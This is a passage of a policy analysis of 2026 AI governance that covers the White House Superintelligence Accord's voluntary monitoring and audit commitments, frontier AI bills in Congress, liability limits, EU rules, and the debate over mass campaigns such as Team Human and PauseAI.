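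Industry money can also backfire. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat, lost a congressional primary in June after becoming Leading the Future's main target. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and other factors may have contributed to the rise in support.

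Votes against data centres could slow AI development more than any petition. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs as warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. But these bans would slow development only in the United States, and companies might build elsewhere. The result could be the one-sided slowdown that critics fear, without inspections or any concession from China in return.

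### The White House accord

Trump at first rejected calls for restraint. Two days after the company leaders asked for a slowdown in September, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). But his government already had a voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described in August. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised the White House for not publishing the arrangement and for exempting open-weight models from testing.

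On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
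2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal requirements or penalties, but Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

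Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place. Tom Wheeler (2026) objects in the Brookings Institution article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. Sam Altman called the accord "much better than nothing" and said more would be necessary (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).

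In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December each would form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 they will put minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board committee meeting. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

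An honest auditor could still be useful, especially if the findings became public. But the accord doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI, so one with excellent controls could comply fully while speeding up.

The accord is some evidence that public worry affects even a president who opposes regulation, since Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears. Team Human can't have contributed to the accord, because the movement began later, in October. Trump gave the public a reassuring document without accepting any limit on AI development, and a government could respond to worried voters the same way again.

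### Sacks's case for leaving it to the companies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that developers who want to slow down can do so themselves. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he would rely on product liability, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, rather than on government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears of harm were overblown and said "this is becoming a panic".

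On this view, nobody has to wait for an international agreement. Voluntary measures have the advantage of speed. The six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, far faster than governments negotiate treaties. OpenAI's 11-day pause also showed that a company can pause alone, at least briefly.

But a longer pause would give rivals time to catch up, which is why the companies asked for common rules. Another weakness of liability is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. At the value of $10 million per life used earlier, a company worth $2 trillion could compensate for at most 200,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 200 million people would cost the company no more than one that killed 200,000, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue, so the threat of lawsuits does too little to deter the very large disasters that worry the campaign.

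### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further, though none of the four proposals is law.

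| Proposal | Main provisions | Could it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan's revised version) | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only if the regulator blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | It could delay releases, with less effect on work inside companies |
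| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Yes, if the government uses the power |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A pause on advanced development, and a ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits | Yes, immediately |

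A developer that must wait for approval before selling a model might still use it internally to build the next one. A release rule would protect the public from an unsafe product but might do little about automated AI research. Casar addressed that danger more directly in November by naming a ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to Team Human's "speed limit". Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. By then, companies would probably have released several more generations of models.

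Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The day after the election, he counted up to 56 of the 100 Senate seats and 261 of the 435 House seats for the Democrats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him, including at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks the election defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, but admits that Trump is unpredictable.

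An international agreement is harder still, because the president, not Congress, would have to negotiate it, and a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make less formal agreements without that vote, but a successor could abandon them more easily. Voters can therefore push Congress towards domestic limits fairly soon, but a slowdown agreed with China depends on changing Trump's mind or waiting for the next president.

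### Brussels and the United Nations

The European Union is the other target for the campaign's signatures. Constantin reports that the EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU also passed a broad AI Act in 2024, although Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the act. These laws regulate products and conduct but don't limit how quickly a company may improve its models.

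Europe has few frontier developers, so it would contribute to a slowdown mainly through its market and its place in the chip supply chain. The chip-equipment maker ASML is Dutch, so petitioning the Dutch government might be as useful as petitioning the EU.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These could help countries reach a common view of the danger, but neither can order anyone to slow AI development.

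### The dispute over mass campaigning

AI safety advocates disagree about whether a popular movement helps their cause. Transformer credits quiet expert work with achievements including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and safety provisions in the EU's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the executive order, and the EU began to retreat. Rules that experts win without public support are easy to repeal because few voters notice.

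PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development and wants to build public support for one. Felix de Simone, its organising director in the United States, used to work on environmental policy, where he learned not to trust an industry to set the terms of debate. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, argues that movements suit AI because the technology moves quickly and unpredictably. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. That campaign took 20 years to get the slave trade banned and about three decades more to end slavery, which is too long for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

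Critics of a mass movement worry that it would push for bad policies. The researcher Anton Leicht expects simplistic slogans to take over the movement and confuse the debate. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm the experts, citing arguments over data centres' water use. The midterms made this worry more concrete because voters acted most decisively against data centres. A law written to satisfy them might protect rivers and electricity bills while doing nothing to prevent loss of control of AI.

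Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks technical experts underestimate the public, but wonders whether very different groups could agree on one goal. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) suggests that they can at least sign the same text. Its backers include teachers, film actors, Christian leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. However, it is much easier to agree on a list of principles than on which one should come first, and Congress may be willing to act on only one.

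De Simone says AI must not become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. So far it hasn't. In Annenberg's survey, 58 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and few people in the AP-NORC poll gave either party an advantage on the issue. But Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* quotes Casar urging Democrats to be "AI populists" and to show voters which party is on their side against the AI companies. This might help Democrats win elections, but it would make a treaty harder to pass, since supporters would need at least 11 Republican votes if every senator voted.

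Leicht warns that popular campaigning threatens the credibility of serious organisations by linking them with "perceived crackpot protesters". In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Rogers says a movement's radical members can draw attention to its cause or discredit everyone in it. She cites Insulate Britain as a group that drew attention to its cause. Its members angered the public by blocking roads, but more moderate groups then found it easier to win support for home insulation. Team Human's supporters sign petitions and watch videos, so the movement runs little risk of being discredited by radical members.

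**Astroturfing.** Opponents can also accuse a professionally run campaign of astroturfing, or faking popular support. They can point to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, which mentions a report that Public First, an AI safety group, had hidden its election spending through a Latino-focused political committee. Petitions can also start with campaign organisers rather than the public. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) explains that the Pro-Human Declaration's organisers asked Ekō, a campaigning group, to help build the largest public campaign on AI in history.

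Team Human's signers can be genuine even though the campaign is professionally organised. The Center for AI Safety openly backs it, and polls show that many people already hold the views the Center wants them to express. The Center could answer most of the suspicion by publishing its funding, any payments to creators and a verified count of signatures by country and district.

The two approaches depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. Experts can write a limit on the pace of AI development that inspectors could enforce, but they can't make a senator fear losing an election. A movement can, but a senator who hears "slow down AI" still doesn't know which bill to support. The three main proposals now before Congress differ enough for Team Human to choose between them. If it made a specific request, it would lose some signatures, but the remaining signatories would be much harder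 to satisfy with another voluntary accord.
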